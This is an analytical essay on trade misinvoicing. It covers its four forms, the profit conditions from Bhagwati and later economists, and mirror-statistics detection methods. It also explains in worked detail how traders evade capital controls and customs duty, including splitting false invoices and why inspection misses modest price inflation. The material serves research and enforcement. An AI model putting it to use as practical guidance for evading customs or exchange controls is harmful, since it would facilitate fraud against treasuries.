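# Trade misinvoicing and the movement of value across controlled borders

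## What trade misinvoicing is and how it moves value

Trade misinvoicing is the deliberate misstatement of the price, quantity or kind of goods on trade documents declared to customs. The goods cross the border openly, as does most or all of the payment. Traders use misinvoicing to move money out of countries that restrict its export, pay less duty, collect subsidies they have not earned, pay bribes and launder criminal money. Customs services deal with it routinely. In *Illicit Financial Flows, Trade Misinvoicing, and Multinational Tax Avoidance*, a policy paper for the Center for Global Development, Forstater (2018) reports that customs in Côte d'Ivoire issued 2,420 fraud reports in 2015, most often for misdeclared values, goods and weights. Economists' estimates of how much money moves this way worldwide differ by very large sums.

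The clearest case is a country with capital controls, which limit or forbid moving money into or out of the country. Under strict controls, a firm cannot wire its savings to a foreign bank, but it can usually still buy foreign currency to pay for imports, because the country needs them. A firm can exploit that exception by misinvoicing.

### One machine at two prices

Suppose an importer wants to buy a machine that a foreign supplier sells for $1.0m. The importer also wants to hold dollars abroad, which its country's rules forbid. The two firms privately agree on the real price but write $1.2m on the invoice.

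The importer shows the central bank the invoice as proof that it needs $1.2m for a permitted purpose. It hands over the equivalent in local currency at the official rate, and the bank wires $1.2m to the supplier. The supplier ships one machine, and a customs officer finds that its model, serial number and weight match the declaration. The importer pays duty on $1.2m, which is more than it would owe on an honest declaration, so a duty collector has little reason to object. Finally, the supplier keeps $1.0m and puts $0.2m into an account that the importer holds abroad, where neither the bank nor the officer can see it.

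The importer now owns a machine worth $1.0m and holds $0.2m abroad. The central bank has given up $1.2m of its reserves, and the economy has gained a $1.0m machine in return. On paper, the payment matches the value of the import. The importer can also enter the machine in its books at $1.2m, which lowers its taxable profit at home. Whether the importer gains overall depends on the duty rate, the supplier's fee and how much more a dollar costs outside the official market.

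Forstater notes that business people in China have overpaid for imports to get around currency controls and build up savings abroad. In Venezuela, the goal was the cheap dollars themselves, which scammers bought from the official currency agency using inflated import invoices.

The value of the machine also depends on where one measures it. Exporting countries generally record goods FOB ("free on board"), their value at the port of departure. Importing countries generally record them CIF ("cost, insurance, freight"), which adds insurance and freight to the port of arrival. If it costs $50,000 to ship and insure the machine, an honest sale appears as $1.00m in the exporting country's statistics and $1.05m in the importing country's. The false $0.2m widens this gap only if the supplier declares the true price to its own customs service. If the supplier files the same $1.2m invoice at home,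 both countries' records include the false amount. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington campaign group, calls this "same invoice faking" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and accepts that its own comparison of national trade records cannot detect it.

### The four forms

Misinvoicing can overstate or understate the value of an import or an export. The table shows each case for goods worth $1.0m, from the perspective of the country with the controls.

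| Form | Invoice | Direction in which value moves | Usual motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-invoiced import | $1.2m | Out: the supplier passes $0.2m to an account abroad | Getting round capital controls, buying cheap official dollars, cutting taxable profit at home, paying kickbacks |
| Under-invoiced export | $0.8m | Out: the buyer pays $0.2m into an account abroad | Holding earnings in a hard currency, evading income tax, evading export restrictions |
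| Under-invoiced import | $0.8m | In: the goods are worth $0.2m more than the recorded payment | Saving customs duty and value-added tax |
| Over-invoiced export | $1.2m | In: $0.2m arrives as export earnings | Collecting export subsidies and tax rebates, giving criminal money a clean origin |

Comparing the value of the goods with the recorded payment shows which way value moves. In an over-invoiced import, more money goes out than the goods coming in are worth. An under-invoiced export also moves value out, because the goods are worth more than the recorded payment coming in. For example, a mining firm that must sell its export dollars to the central bank ships copper worth $1.0m and invoices $0.8m. The firm brings the $0.8m home, as the law requires, and the buyer pays the other $0.2m abroad.

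Whether an under-invoiced import is a net inflow depends on how the importer pays the undeclared part of the price. The supplier still wants its full $1.0m, but the invoice covers only $0.8m, so the importer has to find the other $0.2m elsewhere. If it comes from an account the importer already holds abroad, the importer has brought foreign wealth home in the form of a machine. If the importer buys dollars on the street and sends them out unofficially, the hidden payment cancels the hidden inflow, and the treasury still loses some duty. Many importers presumably under-invoice only to save duty. Nitsch (2017), in *Trade Misinvoicing in Developing Countries*, judges this practice probably the most prominent form of misinvoicing, because the saving is immediate and customs officers find a declared value hard to verify.

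The best-documented case of over-invoiced exports in his survey is Turkey. In the early 1980s its government promoted manufactured exports with tax rebates, subsidised credit and preferential access to foreign exchange and duty-free imports. The economists Celâsun and Rodrik found that exporters responded by substantially inflating their invoices or declaring exports that never took place. They concluded that a "non-negligible share" of the export boom after 1980 existed only in the statistics.

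Global Financial Integrity classes over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports as illicit outflows, and under-invoiced imports and over-invoiced exports as illicit inflows. This reasonably describes where value goes on paper. Nitsch objects to inferring a motive from the direction, which would make every over-invoiced import a case of capital flight. He gives a good counterexample, which depends on the kind of goods declared.

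### False codes, false quantities and goods that never sailed

Customs classifies every product under an HS code, whose first six digits are the same in all countries, and the code determines the duty. In Madagascar, fertilisers, books and some cereals enter free of tariff and value-added tax. In a 2016 study, Chalendard, Raballand and Rakotoarisoa found that the country recorded far larger imports of these products than its partners recorded as exports, because importers were bringing in taxable goods under tax-free codes. In the statistics this looks like over-invoiced fertiliser, a sign of capital flight, but the motive was to save duty and no money need have left the country. They estimated that customs fraud caused a total loss equal to at least 30 percent of non-oil customs revenue in 2014, and that false codes accounted for slightly less than half of that loss.

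A false code can also get goods past a ban. Many countries forbid the export of cultural objects without a permit, while the countries that buy them charge no tariff and may confiscate misdeclared pieces. The owner therefore has a reason to misdeclare an object when it leaves but declare it correctly when it arrives. Fisman and Wei, whose work Nitsch also describes, found that the resulting gap between export and import records rises with corruption in the exporting country.

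Misstating quantities moves value in the same way as misstating prices. If a container holds 22 tonnes of copper at $4,000 a tonne and the exporter declares 20, copper worth $8,000 leaves unrecorded, and the buyer can pay for it wherever the exporter chooses. Traders can also misstate the destination, for instance to evade sanctions. This is easier when goods pass through a trading hub such as Hong Kong as re-exports, which are imported goods exported again with little or no change. Khan, Andreoni and Roy (2019) point out in *Illicit Financial Flows* that each stop adds another invoice and another customs service, and that the parties to the fraud may then be in several countries.

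In the extreme case, no goods are shipped at all. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2020), a joint study by the FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, lists such "phantom shipments" beside false invoicing among the established techniques. If the machine did not exist, the importer would move the whole $1.2m abroad instead of $0.2m. But customs officers would have nothing to inspect, so the importer would need forged shipping papers or a bribed official.

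Trade misinvoicing does not have to involve criminal earnings. Trade-based money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime by moving value through trade, and Global Financial Integrity describes misinvoicing as a mechanism that launderers can use. An importer that misinvoices to move honestly earned money out of the country has lied to customs and broken the exchange rules, but it has not laundered money.

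### Smuggling and transfer pricing

Misinvoicing uses a gateway, a permitted crossing point between a controlled economy and the outside, such as a customs post or a currency exchange. Smuggling avoids the gateway, as when dealers have taken the gemstone tanzanite out of Tanzania in private cars and with Maasai herdsmen, leaving no customs record. Nitsch uses "smuggling" only for trade that is completely hidden from the authorities. Khan and colleagues call that "pure smuggling" and use "technical smuggling" for goods that a trader reports falsely. Their terms are less helpful because they give one name to two different operations. A misinvoicing trader relies on a stamped declaration, which a smuggler doesn't have and would need to buy official dollars from the central bank or claim an export subsidy. A single shipment can involve both, as when an exporter sends 20 kg of gold and declares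 5 kg.

Transfer pricing is harder to separate from misinvoicing. A transfer price is the price at which one company in a multinational group sells to another. Tax law in most countries requires it to match what unrelated firms would have agreed, but the group benefits from prices that leave its profit where tax is low. Many mining companies, for example, sell their output through a subsidiary in a marketing hub. The subsidiary keeps 2 to 4 percent of the value, or as much as 6 percent if it takes possession of the metal or bears unusual risk. Australia has challenged BHP Billiton over the size of such a charge. In a case like that, the invoice shows the price the two companies used, and the dispute is over whether that price was fair. Misinvoicing differs because the price on the invoice, such as the $1.2m for the machine, is not one that the parties agreed to.

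A United Nations (2016) paper for its tax committee cites separate definitions of misinvoicing and abusive transfer pricing from a High-level Panel on illicit flows from Africa. The panel defines misinvoicing as misrepresenting price or quantity in order to hide or accumulate money in other jurisdictions, and abusive transfer pricing as manipulating a price to shift profit, usually from a higher-tax to a lower-tax country. Forstater criticizes the panel for conflating the two when it interpreted its figures. She does not claim that multinationals always act legally. She had already written, in *Illicit Flows and Trade Misinvoicing* (2016), that a company that uses transfer prices to move money to an anonymous shell company, for bribes or embezzlement, is breaking the law and deceiving its own shareholders.

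### The dispute over "illicit"

The most common definition of an illicit financial flow is money or value that crosses a border and is illegal in its source, transfer or use. Some authors also include legal tax avoidance. The choice of definition has mattered in practice since 2015, when the United Nations included a significant reduction in illicit financial flows in target 16.4 of its Sustainable Development Goals and proposed to measure progress by the total value of the flows. Including legal avoidance changes that total and makes multinationals a principal target of efforts to reduce it.

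Forstater defends the narrow definition against four arguments. Advocates of the wide definition say that "illicit" has always meant improper as well as illegal. She answers that the law supplies the relevant rules where the question is who owns an asset, and that the target itself lists illicit finance beside arms trafficking and organised crime. They also argue that much illegality goes unpunished, and she replies that undetected fraud is still fraud. The third argument is that avoidance is a grey area. She replies that courts and anti-abuse rules already strike down some schemes, which may then count as illicit, and that the remedy for the rest is to change the law. Finally, campaigners say that governments agreed on the wide meaning, but she finds no record that they ever did. Her reply about the meaning of "illicit" is the weakest. Raymond Baker, who founded Global Financial Integrity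 and helped coin the phrase, recalled choosing the word partly because it was slightly less demanding than "illegal".

Khan and colleagues, in a paper written for the UN trade body UNCTAD, propose defining illicit flows as those that rest on an abuse of power and damage society, whether or not they are legal. They argue that a purely legal test wrongly includes small traders in largely informal economies who could not comply with every rule if they tried, as well as people moving their capital away from a government that is expropriating them by law. They say it also misses harmful avoidance and rulers who legally send abroad what they have legally seized. Forstater fears that a wide definition would weaken the rule of law. Khan and colleagues reply that many countries have only rule *by* law, where the powerful write the statutes, and that enforcing every such statute does nothing for the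 rule of law. They admit that their own test requires subjective judgement and propose to settle it by agreeing on a list of specific flows.

The two definitions treat the importer's $0.2m differently. Under the narrow definition it is illicit because the transfer broke the exchange rules. Under the wide one, the answer depends on whether the owner was looting the firm or protecting savings from a predatory state. Forstater's separation is more useful for measuring or preventing misinvoicing, since a false customs declaration and an aggressive transfer price leave different evidence and need different investigators. Her opponents do not really dispute this, as they also want separate indicators for separate flows. In its measurement guidelines, UNCTAD counts both misinvoicing and tax avoidance by multinationals as illicit flows but gives each its own heading and methods.

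### Why the gateway stays open

A government has to keep selling dollars for imports because the country needs foreign machines, fuel and medicine. Refusing to sell them would end over-invoiced imports, but it would cut off these goods too. Exports also have to continue, because they earn the dollars. The government therefore has to allow trade and rely on inspection to catch misinvoicing.

Inspection catches some kinds of misinvoicing more easily than others. Forstater ranks gross misstatements of quantity as very easy to detect, since an officer can open the container, and large misstatements of price as relatively easy, above all for commodities. Small misstatements of price are hard to detect because the officer needs detailed knowledge of the market. Copper has a reference price against which an officer can check the declared one, but a machine built to order may have none. Examining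 the machine and its papers won't reveal a false price that two firms agreed in private. Global Financial Integrity offers customs services a tool that compares invoices with the range of prices for the same goods in 43 large trading countries, but it flags only those that are off by orders of magnitude, so it would miss an extra 20 percent on a specialised machine.

Banks also miss false trades. Some of them handle the shipping documents along with the payment, but the documents follow no standard form and take time to verify, as the British government handbook *Common techniques of trade-based money laundering* explains. Customs brokers, freight forwarders and public agencies each hold other pieces of evidence, but the FATF–Egmont Group study found restrictions on how far they may share it. Governments could require traders to report suspicious deals, as banks must, but Sullivan and Smith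 (2011), in *Trade-based money laundering*, a report for the Australian Institute of Criminology, record the concern that this would be very costly and very difficult to organise.

Tighter inspection can also simply shift trade to other routes. When Philippine customs hired private firms to inspect goods from certain countries before shipment, importers buying from those countries began routing their goods through export processing zones, which were exempt from duty.

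## Theory: when a false invoice pays

Whether the importer gained by over-invoicing its machine depends mainly on the duty rate and the parallel premium, the percentage by which the unofficial price of foreign currency exceeds the official price. In 1964 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati argued that importers have a reason to under-invoice when the duty is higher than the premium. Biswas and Marjit, in *Interpreting Trade Statistics in Regulated and Deregulated Markets*, developed this argument into a model of exports and imports, with India in mind.

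Let *b* be the parallel premium, *t* the duty rate, *s* the export subsidy rate and *m* the misdeclared amount, converted into local currency at the official rate. If a dollar costs 10 pesos at the central bank and 13 on the parallel market, *b* is 30 percent. If a trader misstates an invoice by $200,000, *m* is 2 million pesos.

### The four profit conditions

Suppose the duty on the machine is 10 percent. To get the extra $0.2m, the importer pays the central bank 2 million pesos and customs another 200,000. The dollars in its foreign account would sell for 2.6 million pesos on the street, so it is 400,000 pesos ahead. In symbols, it pays *m* + *tm* for something worth (1 + *b*)*m*, and its gain is

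*m*(*b* − *t*).

An importer that wants to keep the dollars abroad gains just as much, because it would otherwise have to buy them on the black market.

Now suppose the duty is 45 percent and the importer declares $0.8m instead. It buys $0.2m less from the central bank, which saves 2 million pesos, and pays 900,000 less in duty. But the supplier still wants its last $0.2m, and those dollars cost 2.6 million pesos on the street. The importer gains 300,000 pesos, or

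*m*(*t* − *b*).

This is the first formula with the sign reversed, so at most one of the two frauds can pay on a given product. With a premium of 30 percent, importers gain by over-invoicing goods with a duty below 30 percent and under-invoicing goods with a duty above it.

For exports, the subsidy takes the place of the duty. A mining firm ships copper worth $1.0m, declares $0.8m and receives a 5 percent subsidy on what it declares. By hiding $0.2m it forgoes 2 million pesos from the central bank and 100,000 in subsidy, but it can sell the hidden dollars for 2.6 million. It gains 500,000 pesos, or

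*m*(*b* − *s*).

An export tax counts as a negative subsidy. If the government taxed copper exports at 10 percent instead of subsidising them, the firm would gain 800,000.

An exporter that declares $1.2m has to produce $0.2m that no customer paid. It buys the dollars on the street for 2.6 million pesos and surrenders them to the central bank for 2 million, losing 600,000. A subsidy of 40 percent brings in 800,000 and leaves it 200,000 ahead, or

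*m*(*s* − *b*).

The subsidy therefore has to exceed the premium. If the government pays subsidies on customs papers without checking that the foreign currency arrives, the exporter doesn't have to buy dollars, and even a small subsidy is enough.

### Adding a profits tax

A tax on profits increases the gain from over-invoicing imports, because the importer can deduct the false cost. Suppose the rate is 25 percent. Over the life of the machine, the importer deducts an extra 2.2 million pesos (the false part of the price plus the duty on it) and saves 550,000 in tax. Its gain rises from 400,000 to 950,000. With a tax rate of *p*, the formula becomes *m*[*b* − *t* + *p*(1 + *t*)].

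The tax saving can make the fraud pay even without a premium. Nitsch thinks inflating imports to cut taxable profit is reasonable only for products largely exempt from duty, but the formula is less restrictive. With a profits tax of 25 percent and no premium, over-invoicing pays at any duty below 33 percent, before counting penalties and the supplier's fee.

Under-invoicing an import raises the importer's profits tax because it reduces the costs the importer can deduct. The importer that gained 300,000 pesos by declaring $0.8m also loses 2.9 million pesos of deductions, which costs it 725,000 pesos in tax and leaves it worse off. To profit, it would also have to hide some of its sales, or already pay little profits tax. Many importers in informal economies presumably fit one of those descriptions.

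Under-invoicing exports also avoids income tax, because the hidden revenue never appears in the exporter's books. Buehn and Eichler include this gain in their model in *Uncovering Smuggling*, and by their formula the copper exporter would gain a further 525,000 pesos. They tested the model on the trade of 86 countries with the United States from 1980 to 2005. The premium and trade taxes had robust effects on misinvoicing, but income tax had only a minor effect. Perhaps firms have easier ways to avoid income tax than misinvoicing.

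### The expected penalty

So far nothing limits the size of the lie. If misstating $0.2m pays, misstating $2m pays ten times as much. Biswas and Marjit therefore subtract an expected penalty *F*(*m*), which covers fines and bribes and rises faster than *m* itself. The importer now goes on adding to the false amount until one more peso would raise the expected penalty by as much as it brings in:

*b* − *t* = *F*′(*m*),

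where *F*′ is the increase in the expected penalty for each additional peso misdeclared.

For example, let the expected penalty be 0.05*m*², in millions of pesos, so that *F*′ is 0.1*m*. An importer with a margin of 20 percent, as in the machine example, stops at 2 million pesos. Its expected penalty is then 200,000 pesos, half of what it gains. If the government doubled the penalty at every level, the importer would stop at 1 million.

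Biswas and Marjit apply the penalty to a trader's whole misstatement. If customs judges each invoice separately, the trader can cut the total expected penalty from 200,000 pesos to 20,000 by spreading the same 2 million pesos over ten invoices, each with an expected penalty of 2,000 pesos. This saving depends on the assumption that doubling a misstatement more than doubles its expected penalty. Forstater's ranking of frauds by how easily customs can detect them suggests that this assumption is realistic for prices.

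Splitting a lie across several invoices can be riskier than telling one large lie if the chance of discovery does not depend on the lie's size. Suppose every false invoice has a 2 percent chance of discovery and a firm that is caught loses its import licence. A firm that submits ten false invoices then has about an 18 percent chance of losing its licence, compared with 2 percent for a firm that submits one. Splitting also loses much of its advantage if customs examines a trader's invoices together.

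Buehn and Eichler conclude that financial incentives decide whether traders over- or under-invoice, while deterrents affect only how much. This is true if the first false peso carries almost no expected penalty, because any difference between *b* and *t* then makes a little cheating worthwhile. It is false if cheating costs money from the first peso. For example, if a foreign supplier keeps 5 percent of the false amount as its fee and the premium is 30 percent, an importer does best to invoice honestly at any duty between 25 and 35 percent. A deterrent with the same effect would stop the fraud altogether for those goods. In their data, higher fines went with less misinvoicing, which would be expected whether deterrents only reduce the amount of fraud or also stop some of it altogether.

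### Opposing incentives on the same invoice

*Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control* (Bhagwati, 1978) describes a conflict between the two main motives for misinvoicing, capital flight and duty evasion. Capital flight calls for overstating the price of an import, while duty evasion calls for understating it. For exports, capital flight calls for a lower price and subsidy fraud for a higher one. Bhagwati points out that both kinds of fraud can occur together, which makes either hard to verify from trade statistics.

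Suppose one importer declares $1.2m for a $1.0m machine at a duty of 10 percent, and another declares $0.8m for $1.0m of cloth at 45 percent. The country records the correct import total of $2.0m, even though the first importer has moved $0.2m abroad and the second has evaded duty on $0.2m. *Determinants of Trade Misinvoicing* (Patnaik, Sen Gupta and Shah, 2010) concludes that national totals are likely to understate the gross flows, because misstatements by firms with different goals offset one another.

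The cloth importer needs an unrecorded $0.2m to pay its supplier, and the machine importer has $0.2m to sell, so the two may even be trading with each other. If they are, no capital has left the country on balance, and the only lasting loss is to the treasury. Bhagwati therefore warned that dollars hidden through misinvoicing may be paying for under-invoiced imports and need not all be capital flight.

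He expected exports to show capital flight more clearly than imports. Exports are seldom heavily taxed or subsidized, so *s* is close to zero and the exporter keeps nearly the whole premium. Almost every import carries some duty, which reduces the gain from over-invoicing, and customs officers have traditionally watched imports more closely because they bring in the revenue. When he compared the records of 28 developing countries with those of their richer partners, exports did show clearer signs of capital flight.

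Opposing incentives also complicate the case for cutting tariffs. Buehn and Eichler suggest that free trade areas could reduce misinvoicing and might even raise government revenue. *Preferential Trade, Mis-invoicing and Capital Flight* (Biswas 2002) finds, in a three-country model, that trade with a low-tariff partner encourages capital flight, while trade at the higher tariff encourages illegal currency dealing at home. Under the formulas, an importer facing a premium of 30 percent has reason to under-invoice goods at a duty of 45 percent. If a trade agreement removes the duty, the same importer can over-invoice them and keep the whole premium. Cutting tariffs ends the evasion of duty, but it also makes capital flight cheaper while exchange controls keep the premium high. The two findings therefore conflict only in countries with a substantial premium.

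### Quotas as hidden tariffs

A quota limits how much of a product may enter the country. If buyers want more than that, the home price rises above what the goods cost to import, and the holder of an import licence keeps the difference. Economists call this margin an implicit tariff, because a tariff of the same size would raise the home price by the same amount. Bhagwati notes that explicit tariffs above 100 percent were fairly rare in the countries he studied, while implicit ones of that size were easy to find. Quotas were therefore more likely than tariffs to produce false invoices and smuggling.

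Governments often set import licence limits in dollars, which made understating the price on an invoice especially useful. Suppose a firm has a licence to import $1.0m of radios, which sell at home for twice their cost at the official exchange rate. It imports $1.25m of radios and declares $1.0m. The extra radios cost $0.25m, or 3.25 million pesos at the street exchange rate, and sell for 5 million. Ignoring any ordinary duty, the firm gains 1.75 million pesos, which is *m*(*t* − *b*) with the implicit tariff of 100 percent in place of *t*. If the licence had limited the number of radios instead, understating the price would not have let the firm import more, and it would have had to lie about the quantity.

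Evidence from Pakistan offers some support. Munir Sheikh, whose work Bhagwati reviews, divided 36 commodities into those under restrictive import licensing and those imported more freely. From 1965 to 1968, the restricted group showed a very strong tendency towards under-invoicing. Sheikh found no relationship between under-invoicing and the exact tariff rate, but he did find a difference between high-tariff and low-tariff groups.

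### From smuggling to exchange controls

Economists first built formal models of illegal trade to find out whether it does any harm. If a tariff makes a country poorer by keeping out cheap goods, smuggling might help by bringing them in. Bhagwati and Hansen examined this possibility in 1973 by adding an illegal route to a standard model of trade. In their model, smugglers pay no tariff but use up real resources avoiding customs, so they get fewer imports per unit exported than a legal trader would before tariffs.

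If the tariff is 30 percent and smuggling also adds 30 percent to the cost of the goods, legal trade and smuggling can coexist, and buyers pay the same price as before. The country is worse off because the government loses revenue and the smugglers spend an equivalent amount on boats, detours and hiding places. Later models gave less clear-cut results. Sheikh changed how the model treated the resources used in smuggling and found that illegal trade alongside legal trade could be beneficial.

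Buehn and Eichler apply Bhagwati and Hansen's result to misinvoicing too, but I.O.U.s and altered invoices use far fewer resources than smuggling goods across the border at night. Most of what the treasury loses on a false invoice goes to the trader and its partner, so the country as a whole may lose much less than the treasury does. Mark Pitt's 1981 model is closer to misinvoicing because its firms use legal trade to hide illegal trade. An under-invoiced shipment combines the two in a single crate, where the $0.8m the importer declares hides the undeclared $0.2m.

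These models dealt mainly with tariffs. Biswas and Marjit added exchange controls and asked how a devaluation would affect recorded trade. Suppose the central bank raises the official price of a dollar from 10 to 12 pesos while the street price stays at 13. The premium falls from 30 percent to about 8. The copper exporter's margin for under-invoicing falls from 25 percent to about 3, so it declares more of its sales. The machine importer, facing a 10 percent duty, no longer gains by over-invoicing and would gain slightly by under-invoicing. Recorded exports rise, recorded imports fall and the official trade balance improves, even if exactly the same goods cross the border. A higher export subsidy or import duty would improve the recorded balance in the same way.

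One weakness of this model is that it takes the street price as given, apart from assuming that devaluation narrows the gap. In Pitt's 1984 model, illegal exports supply the black market with dollars and illegal imports create the demand for them. A higher duty then leads more importers to under-invoice and need street dollars, which raises the premium and increases what exporters gain by hiding their earnings.

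Biswas, Marjit and Sarkar (2019), in *Misinvoicing Trade & Informal Capital Movements*, infer that hidden export earnings paid for hidden imports in India's trade with the United States, where Indian records mostly understate both exports and imports. In quarterly data from 1960 to 2017, changes in export misinvoicing helped predict later changes in import misinvoicing. This timing is suggestive, but it does not show how any particular dollar was spent, and they acknowledge that public data cannot separate the money spent on imports from the money invested abroad.

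### A partner, a settlement and a price

All these calculations assume that the trader has a cooperating partner abroad, a way to settle the difference without recording it, and a price that customs cannot easily check.

The choice of partner matters most when the partner receives the false amount. A supplier that receives $1.2m for a $1.0m machine could keep the extra $0.2m, and the importer would find it awkward to sue. A company that the importer secretly owns is a safer partner. An importer that under-invoices may need less help, since it can forge an invoice for a lower amount itself, provided the supplier accepts part of its payment through another channel.

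*Import Tariff Led Export Under-invoicing* (Biswas) describes an importer who pays the foreign exporter a share of the duty saved. In return, the exporter understates the sale to its own customs service by the same proportion, a practice called same-invoice faking. The exporter would otherwise have no reason to lie, because it faces neither an export tax nor a parallel premium. Suppose the duty saved is 900,000 pesos and the importer expects penalties of 100,000. If the two have equal bargaining power and nothing to gain without a deal, they split the remaining 800,000 equally, so each gets 400,000.

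The importer also has to pay for the undeclared goods. Biswas assumes that it first uses savings abroad and then, when those run out, secretly buys dollars from exporters at home. It does so even if the currency floats freely, because large purchases in the legal market would attract attention. High tariffs can therefore create a black market even without exchange controls. Biswas also argues that a premium in this market would break up the partnership, because the importer's profit would fall while the foreign exporter, who cannot see the premium, would insist on the old share. This is less convincing, since two firms that have already negotiated one secret payment could presumably negotiate a smaller one.

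A firm that both exports and imports has a simpler solution. It can under-invoice its copper, leave $0.2m abroad and use that money to pay the hidden part of its import bill. Adding the two gains gives *m*(*b* − *s*) + *m*(*t* − *b*), which is *m*(*t* − *s*). The premium drops out because the firm doesn't use the black market. With a duty of 45 percent and a subsidy of 5 percent, it gains 800,000 pesos. If the premium rose above 45 percent, however, the firm would gain more by selling the dollars on the black market than by using them to evade duty.

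The easier a price is to check, the faster the expected penalty rises with each peso misdeclared. Buehn and Eichler assume that small, valuable goods such as jewellery are the easiest to misreport, because traders can hide them physically. That assumption suits smuggling and false quantities better than false prices, which depend on whether a customs officer knows what the goods should cost. Bhagwati's example of goods that are hard to price is machinery made to order. He adds that a country's average tariff is a poor guide to the incentive to misinvoice, since a high duty on goods with well-known prices may produce little fraud while a moderate duty on specialised equipment produces a lot. Chile, Colombia and Turkey at times banned imports of used goods, partly because customs officers could not reliably value second-hand machines.

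## Mirror statistics: comparing two countries' records of the same trade

Researchers can't easily observe whether traders act on these incentives, because a good false invoice looks just like an honest one. But a shipment that passes openly through customs is recorded in both the exporting and the importing country, and economists call these paired records mirror statistics. When only one record is false, the two don't match. The difference that remains after adjusting for freight and insurance is called the value gap.

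The economist Oskar Morgenstern discussed the reasons for such mismatches in 1950. In 1964 Bhagwati used them to look for fraud in Turkey.

### Turkey, then 28 developing countries

Bhagwati compared Turkey's import records for 1960 and 1961 with the export records of Italy, Germany, the United States, France and the Netherlands. Turkey's figures should have been higher, because countries normally record imports CIF and exports FOB, but for some categories of goods they were lower. After allowing for possible statistical causes, he concluded that Turkish importers had been under-invoicing to save duty.

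Importers mostly had an incentive to under-invoice. Duties on these goods were rarely below 10 percent and reached 30, while the parallel premium had rarely exceeded 15 percent. Under-invoicing is profitable only when the duty exceeds the premium, so the argument is strong for the most heavily taxed goods and weaker for those with duties near 10 percent. The gaps were also concentrated in manufactures, especially machinery, where customs officers had no standard price to check against.

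A gap of this kind is good evidence because freight would normally make Turkey's figure the higher one. If a machine costs $50,000 to ship, the importer has to understate its value by more than that before Turkey's figure drops below the exporting country's. Nitsch (2010) points out in *Trade Mispricing and Illicit Flows* that the same test is little help in finding capital flight. Over-invoiced imports and under-invoiced exports both widen the gap that freight already produces, so a researcher looking for them has to know the freight cost.

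Bhagwati faced this problem when he, Anne Krueger and Chaiyawat Wibulswasdi looked for capital flight from 28 developing countries, mostly with data for 1966. They compared each country's recorded exports to the rich countries of the OECD with the OECD countries' recorded imports from it. For 26 of the 28, the recorded imports were larger. After they allowed a "crude" 10 percent for freight and insurance, 20 countries still appeared to under-invoice their exports.

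Data from the United States and Canada provided a check, because both countries recorded imports FOB, so freight could not explain a gap. Of the 20 countries, all but Pakistan still showed a gap in the same direction, and in 16 of them it was at least 5 percent of recorded imports. But some gaps were much smaller than those with the OECD countries as a whole. Honduras's fell from 27 percent to about 4 percent, and India's from 24 percent to 5 percent. For countries like these, the 10 percent allowance for freight may have been too small.

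Bhagwati found support in the black-market rates, since 11 of the 19 countries had premiums above 10 percent. But the premiums and the gaps matched only loosely. Mexico, the Philippines, Iran and Greece had gaps of 14 to 21 percent in the North American data but premiums of 4 percent or less. India had a premium of 74 percent and a gap of only 5 percent, and Pakistan had a premium of 75 percent and no gap in that direction. He cautioned that the premium figures might be unreliable and that the comparison contained considerable statistical noise. The import results were mixed, as he had expected. Seven countries recorded imports more than 10 percent above their partners' exports, while 15 recorded less than their partners did.

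### Global Financial Integrity's procedure

Global Financial Integrity, a campaign group, made the method famous by using it to estimate worldwide totals, which critics dispute. The group describes its procedure in *Value Gap Methodology* and *Mirror Analysis Methodology*. UNCTAD has kept a refined version and lists it first among the six methods that countries have tested for the UN indicator on illicit financial flows.

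The data come from Comtrade, the United Nations database of country-reported trade, which supplies about 15 million records a year at the six-digit HS level. The group pairs each country's record with its partner's for the same product and year. Each record covers every shipment of that product between the two countries in that year, so a single gap between paired records may combine thousands of invoices.

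Many records have no usable match in the other country's data. The group discards "orphaned" imports, which the exporting country did not report, and "lost" exports, which the importing country did not report. It also discards pairs in which a value or quantity is zero or missing, or in which the two countries measured quantity in different units. Between 2000 and 2015, the discarded records made up about 26 percent of the records on average. For Indonesia in 2016, the group kept $90.7bn of the $135.7bn of reported imports and $122.2bn of the $144.5bn of reported exports.

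Excluding records that have no match in the partner country's data is a sensible precaution, since the gap may reflect only poor reporting. But it also removes any trade that one side hid completely. The World Bank's Discrepancy Index keeps these records and scores each pair from −1 (an import with no matching export) to 1 (an export with no matching import).

Next, the group adjusts for re-exports through Hong Kong. Hong Kong's statistics office publishes re-export figures detailed enough to help connect the original exporter with the final buyer, and the group has applied them at the six-digit level for 2000 to 2016. The group says there are not enough data to do this fully for trading hubs in general.

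The group must then convert CIF import values to FOB. Earlier estimates assumed that freight and insurance added 10 percent. The group now predicts this margin with a regression on the distance between the two countries, whether they share a border or are landlocked, the product's world price, trade agreements and level of development.

To fit this regression, *Value Gap Methodology* uses only pairs whose quantities differ by less than 5 percent and whose import unit value is between one and two times the export unit value. The group follows the OECD, which argued that including goods that seem cheaper on arrival makes freight look too cheap. But random errors push some ratios up and others below one, so dropping only the low ones makes freight look too expensive. *Mirror Analysis Methodology* gives nearly the opposite rule, with quantities that differ by more than 2.5 percent and unit-value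 ratios above 1.8 or below 0.8. Presumably these are the records the group removes, since otherwise it would be fitting the model to its worst data.

Finally, the group gives each gap a weight that depends on how well the two countries agree about quantity. If *Q*ᴅ is the quantity that the developing country reports and *Q*ᴀ the quantity that its advanced partner reports, the weight is

*w* = 1 − |*Q*ᴅ − *Q*ᴀ| / max(*Q*ᴅ, *Q*ᴀ).

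When the two countries report the same quantity, the weight is 1 and the whole gap counts. If one reports twice the quantity that the other does, half the gap counts.

### One gap worked by hand

In an example from *Value Gap Methodology*, Indonesia reports $5m of alarm clocks imported from China, and China reports exports of only $3m. Suppose the regression predicts a margin of 5 percent for freight and insurance. Indonesia's figure becomes $5m ÷ 1.05, or $4.76m, and the gap is $1.76m. Suppose also that Indonesia reports 500,000 clocks and China 400,000. The weight is then 1 − 100,000/500,000, or 0.8, and the weighted gap is

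0.8 × $1.76m = $1.41m.

The group would classify this as import over-invoicing by Indonesia. If China had reported the higher value, the group would have classified it as import under-invoicing. It totals the four forms separately. For Indonesia in 2016, it found $6.1bn of over-invoiced and $11.8bn of under-invoiced imports, and $10.0bn of over-invoiced and $10.6bn of under-invoiced exports.

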